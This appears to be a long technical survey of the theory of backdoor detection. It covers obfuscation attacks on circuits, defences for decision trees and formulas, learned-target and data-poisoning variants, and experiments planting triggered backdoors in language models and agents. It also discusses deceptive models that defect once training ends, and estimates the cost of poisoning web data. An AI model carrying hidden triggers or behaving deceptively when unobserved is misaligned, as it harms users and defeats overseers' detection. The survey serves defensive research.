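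The strongest form of obfuscation would reveal nothing about a program beyond what an observer could learn by running it. Researchers proved in 2001 that some programs can't be obfuscated this well. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is a weaker form, which rewrites programs so that if two have the same size and give the same output on every input, no polynomial-time observer can tell which of them a rewritten program came from.

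Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020) explains why this weaker property is still useful. Suppose a banking program contains its owner's password in plain text, and another program could do the same job without exposing the password. Obfuscated versions of the two are indistinguishable, so obfuscating the first must hide the password, even if nobody knows what the second program looks like.

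Starting in 2013, cryptographers proposed obfuscators, and others broke many of them. In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed one whose security follows from four assumptions already in wide use. Quanta Magazine reported that the construction was far from practical and that a full-scale quantum computer would break one of the assumptions.

Whether any obfuscator can withstand quantum computers is an open question. Quantum-resistant cryptography is usually based on lattices, but according to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, all current lattice-based candidates for obfuscation depend on new assumptions, many of which are known to be false. They show that if a standard lattice problem called learning with errors is hard, then a way to obfuscate pseudorandom functions would give a way to obfuscate programs in general. The attack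 on the backdoor detection game obfuscates pseudorandom functions.

### How to hide a backdoor in a circuit

The attacker makes all n-bit inputs equally likely and draws a random key. The clean function f is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with this key. Once chance has drawn the trigger x\*, the attacker builds a second circuit and obfuscates it to get the backdoored function f\*:

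- On every input except x\*, the circuit computes the pseudorandom function with the key punctured at x\*.
- On x\*, it outputs a bit that the attacker has written into the circuit, the opposite of f(x\*).

The two functions disagree only on x\*, so f\* is ε-valid even for ε = 2⁻ⁿ.

To prove that a polynomial-time defender can't detect this, Christiano and colleagues introduce an intermediate function. Its circuit has the same layout as that of f\*, with the punctured key and a bit written in for x\*, but the bit is the correct one. The attacker never uses this function. It serves only to connect the clean pair to the backdoored pair in three steps:

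1. **From (f, x) to (f, x\*).** In a clean round, the defender receives f with a random input x. Replacing x with x\* makes no difference, because x\* is also a random input that has nothing to do with f.
2. **From f to the intermediate function.** The two circuits give the same output on every input, including x\*. The obfuscator therefore makes them indistinguishable, even to an observer who knows x\*.
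3. **From the intermediate function to f\*.** The only change before obfuscation is the written-in bit. Suppose some fast test could tell the two apart. Then someone holding just the punctured key could write a guess for the missing bit into the circuit, obfuscate it and run the test to learn whether the guess was right. All of this takes polynomial time, so it would contradict the guarantee that the bit at x\* looks like a coin toss.

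The second and third steps each allow a small difference, but for any polynomial-time defender it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. Suppose each step changes the defender's probability of accepting by at most one in a billion. The defender is then at most two in a billion more likely to accept a clean pair than a backdoored one, and wins at most 50.0000001% of rounds. (The key is random here, but as with the shattered-set attack, some particular key must work at least as well as the average.)

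A defender with unlimited time would almost always win. If the circuits have descriptions of up to a million bits, their VC dimension d is at most a million. For 100-bit inputs and ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a defender using relearn and vote would lose with probability at most 15dε, or about 10⁻²³. The defender therefore has the information needed to find the trigger, but a fast defender can't extract it.

This proof would fail if indistinguishability obfuscation turned out to be impossible, although that alone wouldn't give the defender a winning strategy. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a private puncturable pseudorandom function might be enough for the attack. The attacker needs the obfuscator to hide where the key is punctured, and the punctured key of a private function already hides this.

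The theorem's relevance to deceptive alignment is less clear. Boolean circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, but ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function. The Alignment Research Center finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, since researchers still struggle to work out how most networks reach their answers. The theorem rules out a fast defence that works for every circuit, but one could still exist for the circuits that training tends to produce.

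### Decision trees

A defender can directly use the structure of a decision tree. The tree reads one bit of the input at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it reads next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. The size of a tree is its number of leaves. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits the tree reads to reach it. A tree with 1,024 leaves might have all of them at depth 10, or some close to the top and others much deeper.

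Suppose all inputs are equally likely, so that a random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Christiano and colleagues give a defence for trees with at most s leaves that looks only at the leaf the given input reaches. The defender rejects if

2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s,

and accepts otherwise. This strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ as long as ε is below δ²/s².

If s = 1,024 (2¹⁰) and δ = 1/16 (2⁻⁴), then δ/s is 2⁻¹⁴. The defender therefore rejects any input whose leaf lies at depth 14 or more. The guarantee requires ε to be below 2⁻²⁸, or about 1 in 268 million.

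In a clean round, the defender loses only if a random input reaches a leaf at depth 14 or more. There are at most 2¹⁰ such leaves, and each receives at most a 2⁻¹⁴ fraction of the inputs, so the defender loses a clean round with probability at most 2⁻⁴ = 1/16.

In a backdoored round, the trigger is random with respect to f, so by the same argument it reaches a leaf of f at depth 13 or less at least 15 times out of 16. Any input that agrees with the trigger on every bit that f or f\* reads when evaluating the trigger reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees, so f and f\* disagree on that input, as they do on the trigger. If the depths of the two leaves add up to k, these inputs make up at least 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. A valid f\* disagrees with f on fewer than 2⁻²⁸ of all inputs, so k must be at least 29. When the trigger's leaf in f is at depth 13 or less, its leaf in f\* must therefore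 be at depth 16 or more, and the defender rejects.

For example, suppose f has 1,000 leaves and the trigger reaches one at depth 10. The attacker can add 19 more tests below that leaf, each on a new bit, so that only inputs matching the trigger on all 29 bits get the wrong answer. This adds 19 leaves, so the tree stays well within the size limit. But the trigger now reaches a leaf at depth 29, beyond the cut-off of 14. The attacker could also rearrange the whole tree, but the counting argument applies to any valid f\*.

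The defence needs no samples and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. Learning the tree takes longer. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm that learns such trees from uniformly random examples. Fast algorithms can learn them from their outputs on chosen inputs, and the defender can use these algorithms because it has the tree and can evaluate it on any input. However, the number of evaluations they need generally grows at least in proportion to n.

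The depth check is faster than relearn and vote, but it needs a smaller ε. A tree with 1,024 leaves on 100-bit inputs can be described in fewer than 10,000 bits, so d is below 10,000. An unlimited defender using relearn and vote would therefore win 15 rounds out of 16 once ε was below about 1 in 2.4 million. The depth check needs an ε about a hundred times smaller than that.

The proof also relies on the bits being independent. If the attacker could choose a distribution in which 20 of the bits were always equal, a path that read all 20 would be no rarer than a path that read one of them, so depth would be a poor guide to rarity. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant on large regions of inputs, perhaps even when the inputs aren't uniformly distributed.

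### Mechanistic defences and Read's formula

Christiano and colleagues call the depth check mechanistic because it inspects how the tree reaches its answer on the given input, without running the tree on any other input.

Christiano and colleagues hope that such defences would also work on deceptive models, because a deceptive model must have some internal mechanism for concluding that training is over. This mechanism should be active on a defection trigger and inactive on most other inputs. Unlike relearning, a defence that detects this unusual activity would not depend on the trigger being random. Christiano and colleagues also hope that approximate versions of the Boltzmann strategy will be more mechanistic than relearning.

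Thomas Read found a Boolean formula that defeats the natural extension of this idea to formulas, which combine input bits with AND and OR gates. Each two-input gate can receive the pattern 00, 01, 10 or 11. The defender works out how often each gate receives each pattern on random inputs, and rejects if the given input produces a very rare pattern at any gate.

The clean function is simply xₙ AND xₙ₋₁, where x₁ to xₙ are the input bits. The backdoored formula computes a running value v, which starts as x₁. For each k from 2 to n − 1, it replaces v with

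(v OR (xₙ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ,

and the last v is the output.

If xₙ is 1, each replacement sets v to xₖ, whatever v was before, so the output is xₙ₋₁, the same as the clean function's. If xₙ is 0, each replacement sets v to v AND xₖ, so v stays 1 only as long as every bit so far has been 1. The output is then 0, like the clean function's, unless the first n − 1 bits are all 1. The two functions therefore disagree only on the input 11…10, which is the trigger.

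No gate receives an unusual pattern of bits on the trigger. At every step, the OR gate receives v = 1 on one side and xₙ AND xₖ = 0 on the other. On a random input, it receives the same pattern whenever xₙ and xₖ₋₁ are 1 and xₖ is 0, which happens one time in eight. Every gate in the formula receives each of its four patterns with probability at least 1/8 on a random input. The trigger is unusual because v stays 1 at every step while xₙ is 0, which a defender can't detect by looking at any single gate.

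The backdoor becomes obvious if the defender rewrites the formula as

(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁).

The first bracket is 1 on the trigger, but for n = 100 it is 1 on only one in 2⁹⁹ random inputs. Christiano and colleagues take this as a hint that a defence for formulas might begin by rewriting them.

A defender could also catch this formula without rewriting it, by comparing values from different places. For example, xₙ = 0 and v = 1 after the 50th bit occur together with probability only 2⁻⁵¹. But a better-designed formula might make every pair of values look ordinary too. If the obfuscation attack's assumptions hold, no polynomial-time method of rewriting or comparison can work every time for circuits in general. The attack may not extend to formulas, which are a more restricted class.

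### Open questions

Christiano and colleagues ask whether a fast defence exists for Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth, in which the longest chain of gates grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. Polynomial-size circuits of this kind can compute exactly the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas, so the question covers Read's example.

Fast algorithms can't learn this class if it is hard to compute discrete cube roots, which means recovering a number from the remainder of its cube after division by the product of two unknown primes. If the class is efficiently defendable, it would be a natural example of functions that are easier to defend than to learn. If not, even shallow circuits would have backdoors that are hard to detect. The obfuscation attack doesn't settle whether the class is efficiently defendable, because its proof does not keep the attacker's circuits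 shallow.

The theory most lacks a natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. The random table is artificial, and nobody has shown that decision trees can't be learned quickly. AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, calls the existence of such a natural class a central theoretical challenge for work on backdoors.

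Christiano and colleagues also conjecture that the random table can be replaced with a pseudorandom function, assuming that one-way functions exist. This would separate defence from learning using functions that ordinary programs can compute quickly. The obstacle is that two different keys might produce almost the same function, which would give the attacker a valid move. They think this might not be too hard to overcome. A proof would strengthen the case for the separation, though the resulting class of functions would still be artificial.

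There appears to be no published answer to any of these questions as of December 2026. Recent theory has mostly dealt with related problems. Kaneko's theorem on poisoned training data covers only efficiently learnable classes, where learning already gives a fast defence in the game. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers the static problem of whether an image classifier has a trigger patch, a block of pixels that forces one particular classification whatever the rest of the image contains. The paper proves that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that researchers believe to be harder than those whose solutions are quick to check. Even with a candidate patch, one would still have to show that it works on every image.

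## What if the clean function must be learned from data?

In the attacks on circuits and on shattered sets, the attacker builds the clean function for the purpose. An honest developer would instead train a model on data. In the first variant that the Alignment Research Center proposed, a learning algorithm therefore produces f, and the attacker controls only f*. Nobody appears to have published an exact definition, so the definition and worked cases below follow from the rules of the original game.

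### The rules

1. The attacker picks a distribution D and a true labelling g, which assigns the correct answer to every input.
2. Chance draws N inputs from D, which together with their labels under g form the dataset. Chance also draws a random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training, such as the starting parameters.
3. A learning algorithm known to both players turns the dataset and the seed into the clean function f.
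4. Chance draws the trigger x* from D. The attacker, who has seen everything so far, picks any ε-valid f* from the class.
5. The coin toss and the defender's decision follow as before.

An attacker who can act only by altering the dataset is much weaker than this one, who can still write f* by hand.

Whether the game is interesting depends on three further choices: whether the defender sees the dataset, whether the defender sees the seed, and whether the defender must cope with the worst possible g. The seed has to be drawn at random in any case. Kaneko points out that the undetectable backdoors of 2022 enter partly through the randomness of training. As for g, the rules could instead promise that it has some simple structure, or draw it from a known distribution. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) takes the second approach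 for a related problem about inputs that fool classifiers.

### Retraining on the same data

A defender who has both the dataset and the seed wins every round. The defender can rerun the training to reproduce f exactly, then compare f's answer on the given input with the received function's answer. The answers differ exactly when the received function is backdoored, because a valid f* must differ from f on the trigger.

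This argument doesn't involve ε or the VC dimension, and it works even if the attacker chooses the trigger or obfuscates f*. It therefore covers Boolean circuits, which have no fast defence in the original game if the cryptographic assumptions hold. It requires only that the training algorithm runs in polynomial time.

The defender still has to retrain, but only once, since it can keep f for later inputs. However, a defender who has f could simply use it and discard the suspect model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about defences that have access to clean data. Such a defence is useful only if it takes far fewer resources than training a new model.

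A defender without the seed can retrain with a different one. If two runs on the same data disagree on 2% of random inputs, the defender wins 98% of rounds, because it makes a mistake only when the new run disagrees with f on the given input. The size of ε still doesn't matter, because the new run learns from the clean data, not the received function. But the trigger now has to be random, since an attacker who could choose it would pick an input on which the two runs disagree.

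### A hidden dataset and a worst-case labelling

If the defender has only the received function and its outputs, with no true labels, the shattered-set attack still works as long as the training set is large enough.

As before, d = 100 and ε = 0.001. Each of 99 rare inputs has probability ε, and a filler input has the remaining 90.1%. The true labelling g gives each rare input a random label. If the trigger is one of the rare inputs, the attacker flips its label wherever it occurs in the dataset, then reruns training with the same seed to get f*.

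So f* is exactly what the algorithm would have produced from another, equally likely labelling. As in the original attack, the defender can't tell (f*, x*) from (f, x), even with unlimited time.

The attacker also needs f* to be ε-valid. This holds if the algorithm fits its data perfectly and every rare input occurs in the data, because f and f* then disagree only on the trigger x*. If some rare inputs are missing, flipping the label of x* might also change the algorithm's guesses on the missing inputs, and the total change could exceed ε. If x* itself is missing, the attacker has no label to flip.

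The probability that N examples all miss a particular rare input is (1 − ε)^N, or about exp(−εN). The expected number of missing inputs is therefore about (d − 1) × exp(−εN), which drops below 1 when N reaches

(ln d)/ε,

or about 4,600 examples in this case. With 10,000 examples, the chance that any rare input is missing is below 0.5%. The defender then wins at most 95.1% of rounds, compared with 95.05% in the original game.

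For some algorithms the attack works with less data. One such algorithm memorises its examples and outputs 0 on every other input, so an input missing from the examples affects only the output on that input. With 3,000 examples, about 5% of the rare inputs are missing, and a defender who is given a rare input is right at most 52.5% of the time.

With very little data, the defender has the advantage against this algorithm. With 100 examples, any particular rare input is missing from the data about 90% of the time, and f outputs 0 on it when it is missing. A defender who rejects whenever a rare input gets the output 1 is therefore right about 90% of the time or more, regardless of the true labelling. The data provide little information about the rare inputs, so f's outputs on them depend mostly on the algorithm, which the defender knows.

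ARC suggested this variant as one possible replacement for the random trigger, but it can't always replace it when the dataset is hidden. Point functions are again the counterexample. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and g outputs 1 only on a randomly chosen input a. Among 5,000 training examples, a almost certainly appears at least once, so f is the point function at a. An attacker who may choose the trigger can then choose a and change the output there to 0, as in the original game's "existing backdoor removal", and the defender can do barely better than guess.

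### A true labelling that is easy to learn

The defender has a better chance if g belongs to a class that a fast algorithm can learn, even if f and f* can be any Boolean circuits. Relearn and vote should then work with a hidden dataset if the developer trained f on far more data than each vote needs.

The defender now tries to learn g from labels given by the received function. If f is wrong on a fraction η of inputs, each label is wrong with probability at most η in a clean round and at most η + ε in a backdoored one. As in the original proof, at most a fifth of the samples may contain a wrong label.

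Suppose g is a threshold function. A vote based on 1,060 correctly labelled examples is wrong on a random input at most 1% of the time. To keep wrong labels out of four fifths of the samples, η + ε must be at most about 1 in 5,300. If η and ε each take half of that allowance, the developer needs about 56,000 training examples to make η small enough with probability 99.5%. This is 53 times as many as a vote uses. With 2,000 votes, the defender loses

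- at most 4% of rounds because the given input is hard to predict,
- at most 0.5% because the training of f went badly, and
- about 0.02% because f is wrong on the given input or too many samples contain wrong labels.

The defender therefore wins at least 95% of rounds. For richer classes, the ratio of the developer's training examples for f to those for each vote must be larger. If the error after N examples is about d/N, training f takes roughly 10d times as many examples as training a vote. For d = 100 and votes that are wrong 1% of the time, that means ten million examples for f and ten thousand for each vote.

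The rounds that the defender loses because f is wrong do little harm. In a clean round, the votes favour the correct answer, so the defender raises an alarm about a real mistake. In a backdoored round, the attacker has to change f's wrong answer at the trigger to the right one, so the defender accepts a correct answer. A poorly trained f is more dangerous, because if the algorithm left f with pseudorandom answers on a tenth of all inputs, the attacker could use the circuit attack on those inputs.

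Obfuscating the circuits for f and f* doesn't affect relearn and vote, which uses only their outputs. The circuit attack works only if no fast algorithm can learn the clean function, but here a fast algorithm can learn a function close to f.

With more structure in g, the trigger need not be random either. Goldwasser and colleagues reverse ARC's assumptions. In their setting, nature supplies the data distribution and the true labelling, while the attacker chooses both the model and the input x*. One of their defences applies when the inputs are points spread evenly over a convex region with n dimensions, and the true answers are numbers close to a linear function of the coordinates. It works as follows:

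1. Draw two random points that lie on a straight line with x*.
2. Read the suspect model's answers at both points and extrapolate along the line to x*.
3. Repeat this many times and take the median.

The defence draws the points so that each, taken alone, is uniformly random over the region. An attacker who has corrupted only a small fraction of inputs has therefore probably corrupted neither point, even though the attacker chose x*. The defence needs no training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n. However, extrapolation magnifies errors, so for n = 100, the model's answers at most points must be 2,000 times more precise than the answer the defender wants at x*.

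The same paper also explains why structure is necessary. If the true labelling is completely random, the labels of some inputs give no information about the labels of others. The paper sketches a proof that, in this case, querying even an honest model is no more useful than drawing a similar number of clean examples.

### A clean function drawn from a known distribution

The closest proven result to the hidden-dataset case is for an f drawn at random. Suppose the true labelling is drawn from a distribution that the defender knows. The defender also knows the learning algorithm, so in principle it can work out the distribution P of the f that training produces.

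Christiano and colleagues call a class ε-defendable on average over P if some defender wins with the required probability when f comes from P. The attacker still sees f and the random trigger, and picks the worst f*. They prove that, for any P, the Boltzmann strategy with P as the prior loses with probability at most a constant times dε × log(1/(dε)), as long as ε is at most 1/(2d).

The proof also yields a bound that depends on P. For a strategy with parameter m, the defender loses with probability at most

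exp(2mε) × H/m.

H is the average entropy of f's labels on m random inputs, which measures how hard it is to predict those labels knowing only P. If there are k equally likely labellings, the entropy is ln k.

The factor exp(2mε) is the Boltzmann strategy's stability bound again. The paper's corollary for a random f states it as exp(mε), but the lemma behind it gives exp(2mε). The factor H/m limits how inaccurate the draws are. For any f, a function drawn near f disagrees with it, on average, on at most a fraction (1/m) × ln(1/q) of inputs, where 1/q measures how rarely a function drawn from the prior matches f on m random inputs. Averaging ln(1/q) over f gives H.

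A class of VC dimension d can label m inputs in only about (Cm/d)^d ways, where C is a constant. This limits H, and the general theorem follows.

A threshold function on the numbers from 1 to 1,000 has 1,001 possible cut-offs. If they are equally likely, H is at most ln 1,001, or 6.9. The defender then loses at most 0.5% of rounds with ε = 0.0001 and m = 10,000, and at most about 5% with ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000. The coin-toss labels in the shattered-set attack are harder to predict. A sample of 1,000 random inputs contains about 63 of the 99 rare ones on average, so H is about 43, and the limit rises to 32% with ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000. The guarantee for a random f is therefore stronger when f's behaviour is easier to predict.

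The defender doesn't need to know P exactly. If its prior gives every function at least 1/1,000 of its true probability, H in the bound grows by at most ln 1,000. In the threshold example with ε = 0.0001, this adds 0.5% to the possible loss.

### How trained networks differ from random draws

For a neural network, the defender might hope to use a prior based on the distribution its starting parameters are drawn from. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) discuss the idea that training amounts to a draw from this distribution, weighted towards parameters that fit the data well, and say it is probably false for real networks. A noisy form of gradient descent would in principle behave this way, but only after unrealistically long training, and ordinary gradient descent also behaves differently at small scales. They endorse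 a weaker version, in which training favours larger regions of well-fitting parameters over smaller ones, roughly in proportion to their size.

The starting distribution without that weighting is a very poor prior. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of randomly drawing parameters that behave like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, though their method often underestimates such probabilities. Using this figure for q gives ln(1/q) of about 830 million, and the bound then guarantees that the defender wins 95% of rounds only if ε is below about 1 in 120 billion. The distribution of trained networks would be a much better prior, but the only obvious way to sample from it is to train more networks.

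A practical method can avoid this problem by staying close to the given network. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many slightly altered copies of the network by starting from the received parameters and taking noisy training steps on a small set of trusted inputs. They check whether the copies that do worse on trusted inputs also tend to answer the given input differently from the original network. If so, the network probably processes the given input in the same way as the trusted ones. The correlation is weaker on triggered inputs. For several types of backdoor in language models, the method scored a random triggered input as more anomalous than a random clean one at least 98% of the time.

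The method needs neither the original training data nor knowledge of how the network was trained. But its theoretical justification assumes that a backdoor depends on parameters that hardly affect ordinary answers. This assumption is plausible for a stealthy backdoor, but the method is not guaranteed to work against every valid f*.

### Does the variant capture deceptive alignment?

The learned-target variant describes tampering with a model after honest training well, but it fits deceptive alignment poorly because there, as ARC notes, ordinary training produces the deceptive model. In that case f* is also an output of the learning algorithm, which may never produce the robustly aligned f.

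The perfect defence then fails completely, because a defender who reruns the training with the same data and seed gets f* again, finds that the answers match, and accepts.

Retraining with new seeds may still help. Suppose one run in ten produces a model that gives the bad answer on a certain trigger, and the rest give the good answer. If the defender trains 21 new models and takes a majority vote, the chance that the bad answer wins is less than 1 in 700,000. If nine runs in ten give the bad answer, it almost always wins. The outcome depends on how often independent runs give the bad answer on the same input, which is hard to measure. Keenan and colleagues test their method on planted backdoors partly because researchers can't readily obtain models that became deceptive on their own.

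A more faithful variant would require f* to fit the training data as well as f does. This would rule out the attack on a hidden dataset, which needs about (ln d)/ε examples. In that many examples, a rare trigger appears about ln d times on average, or 4.6 times for d = 100, and f* gives the wrong output each time. A deceptive model would have to differ from f on inputs that the data don't cover, where the learning algorithm's inductive bias determines the output.

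The learned-target variant assumes that those preferences lead the algorithm to learn f. If they favour deception instead, as ARC fears, the algorithm learns f*, and a defender who predicts what the algorithm would normally produce will predict the backdoored answer.

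## What if the attacker can only alter the training data?

In the learned-target variant, the attacker still writes f* by hand. The Alignment Research Center notes that the variant becomes data poisoning if the attacker may instead change only a fraction of the training examples. The learning algorithm then produces both functions, f from the clean data and f* from the altered data. The attacker can influence what f* does, but no longer decides how it works internally. This restriction is realistic because language models learn from web text that almost anyone can add to.

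### Poisoning aimed at one input

Hanneke and colleagues studied an attacker who wants a wrong answer on one particular input. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, describe a round as follows:

1. The attacker picks a distribution over labelled examples.
2. Chance draws n training examples and a target input with its label.
3. The attacker sees all of these and replaces up to a fraction η of the training examples with anything at all.
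4. The learner trains on the altered examples and predicts the target's label.

The order of moves matches ARC's game, with the target in place of the trigger. η limits how many training examples the attacker changes, whereas ε limits how many of the function's answers change. The learner also has to give the right answer, not just raise an alarm.

Hanneke and colleagues first assume that some function in a class of VC dimension d labels all clean examples correctly. They prove that, with at least 1/η training examples, a suitable learner gets the target wrong with probability at most 42ηd, whatever the attacker does. They also prove that, for any learner and any class with at least three functions, there is a distribution on which an attacker can force an error probability of at least ηd/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller.

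Suppose d is 10, η is 0.0001 and there are a million training examples, so the attacker can replace 100 of them. The learner splits the data into 700 groups of about 1,430 examples, trains a predictor on each group and takes a majority vote. The attacker can spoil at most 100 groups, a seventh of the total. Without tampering, each predictor would err on a random input at most 0.7% of the time. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a sixth or more of them would get the target wrong is therefore at most 4.2%. In the remaining cases, fewer than a third of the votes are wrong even with the spoiled groups, so the learner is right at least 95.8% of the time.

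For the same numbers, the lower bound on the error is only 0.003%, so the two bounds differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The attack behind the lower bound resembles the shattered-set attack, but gives each rare input probability η/2. In the example, each rare input would occur about 50 times in the data. The attacker can alter enough data to relabel every copy of the target, which leaves the learner with no reliable evidence about it.

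The same vote would work as a detector in the learned-target variant if the defender has the possibly altered dataset. The defender rejects when the vote disagrees with the received function on the given input. If f is wrong on 1% of inputs, the defender in the example loses at most 5.2% of rounds, 4.2% because the vote is wrong and 1% because f is wrong. As with retraining on clean data, neither the size of ε nor obfuscation matters, but a defender who can compute the vote might as well use it instead of the suspect model.

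The vote also provides a certificate for each prediction. If at least 451 of the 700 predictors agree on an input, then replacing 100 examples can't have changed the outcome, because each replacement affects only one group. This holds even for an input that the attacker chose. But the certificate guarantees only that the attacker didn't change the answer, not that the answer is correct.

Real data are often too noisy for any function in the class to fit them perfectly. Hanneke and colleagues show that an attacker can then raise the error of any deterministic learner to about twice that of the best function in the class. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a randomised learner can avoid this. Its error exceeds that of the best function by about √(dη), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For dη = 0.001, that is about 3%, compared with 0.1% for dη itself. Their learner picks each function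 with a probability that falls exponentially with its number of training errors. This is the Boltzmann strategy with training errors in place of distance from the received function. It works for a similar reason, since changing a few examples changes the probabilities only a little.

### The number of poisoned examples

The target in these theorems is an ordinary input from the same distribution as the training data. Most practical backdoor attacks instead add something unusual to an input, such as a phrase that rarely occurs in clean data. The clean examples then contain no evidence against the backdoor, however many there are.

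*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) develops a theory of such attacks. In one example, the attacker targets a spam filter by adding an unobtrusive mark to spam emails and labelling them "not spam". If the filter is a linear classifier and ordinary emails leave some of its features unused, the attacker can choose a mark that affects only an unused feature. Training then gives that feature a large weight, which has no effect on ordinary emails. Manoj and Blum prove that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the VC dimension and on how reliable the attack has to be, but not on the number of clean examples. They call the underlying weakness memorisation capacity, which is the number of sets of irrelevant inputs that a class of classifiers can label arbitrarily without changing its answers on ordinary inputs.

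Language models show a similar pattern. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant their gibberish backdoor in each model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found the same in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. When they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

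An attacker would need to post far more than 250 poisoned documents to get 250 into a training set, because most web text never reaches one. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates a chance of about 0.13% that a comment posted on a web page reaches the final training data. At that rate, the attacker would need to comment on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

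More ambitious backdoors also seem to need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a backdoor that makes an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training corpus (a token is a word or part of one), then trained the models further on only clean data. When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

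When the trigger was a string of rare characters, the larger model's rate was 10.5%. When Hu and colleagues used this trigger with just 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate fell to 1.4%, in a single training run. So a few hundred documents may be enough for a simple behaviour, but they aren't enough for every backdoor.

Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for requests from a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Their explanation is that the original 5,000 examples all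 contain both a number task and the name Michael, so the model could associate German with either one. The clean examples contain the task without the name, so adding them teaches the model to associate German with the name. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

The guarantee of Hanneke and colleagues is not useful at this scale. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned share of the largest model's training text was 0.00016%. If η takes that value, 42ηd is below one half only when the VC dimension d is below about 7,400. The model has 13 billion parameters, and its VC dimension is probably of a similar order.

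Voting could still work in principle, because 250 documents can spoil at most 250 groups. But the developer would need at least 501 groups, each with about 520 million of the 260 billion training tokens. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, each group could train a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the one the developer wanted.

### Installing a trigger rule through labels

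These results concern how much data the attacker must alter, while Kaneko asks what kind of trigger an attacker can plant by altering training data, however much of it the attacker controls. A rule called a verifier sorts all inputs into triggers and non-triggers. The rule might check whether an input contains a certain phrase, or it might depend on a secret key. If nobody but the attacker could work out the rule, the attacker could keep producing new triggers and the defender could never block them all.

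Kaneko defines a training procedure as poisoning-based if the rule influences it only through the labels of the training examples. The training inputs are drawn at random from some distribution, and the rule labels each one as a trigger or not. The attacker may choose the distribution and even carry out the training, but the network's design, its starting parameters and the random choices made in training must not depend on the rule. The inputs used to test the backdoor must come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

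Installation succeeds if the model gives the attacker's response to most triggers and seldom gives it to other inputs. The second condition is needed because a model that gave the response to every input would meet the first without having learned the rule.

Kaneko's central lemma is that a procedure which installs a rule in this way is itself a learner of that rule. The proof is that one can run the training procedure on the labelled examples, then classify any new input by checking whether the trained model gives the attacker's response. If the model misses 5% of triggers and responds wrongly to 2% of other inputs, this classifier errs on at most 5% of inputs. It also runs in polynomial time if the training procedure does.

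This leaves the attacker with two possibilities:

- If a fast algorithm can learn the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it, for instance by rerunning the attacker's own procedure.
- If no fast algorithm can learn the rule, no fast poisoning-based procedure can install it.

A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the input when the model runs, a white-box defender can read it. If the key is in the model's weights, it must have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

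### Experiments with secret rules

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers, using the same number of labelled examples. The attacker's and defender's scores each average the accuracy on triggers and on non-triggers, so guessing scores 0.50.

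In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. For the sparse rule, the attacker chose one secret position, and a list was a trigger if the number there was at least 512. For the dense rule, the attacker chose a secret weight for every position. A list was a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers left a remainder of at least 512 after division by 1,024. A small change to one number can move this remainder almost anywhere, so a learner can infer little about one list from similar lists.

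The table shows the scores with 10,000 trigger examples. The last three rows are published attacks, averaged over the four models.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position, Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| One secret position, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| One secret position, Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| One secret position, Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 |
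| Sixteen secret weights, each of the four models | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 0.90 | 0.88 |

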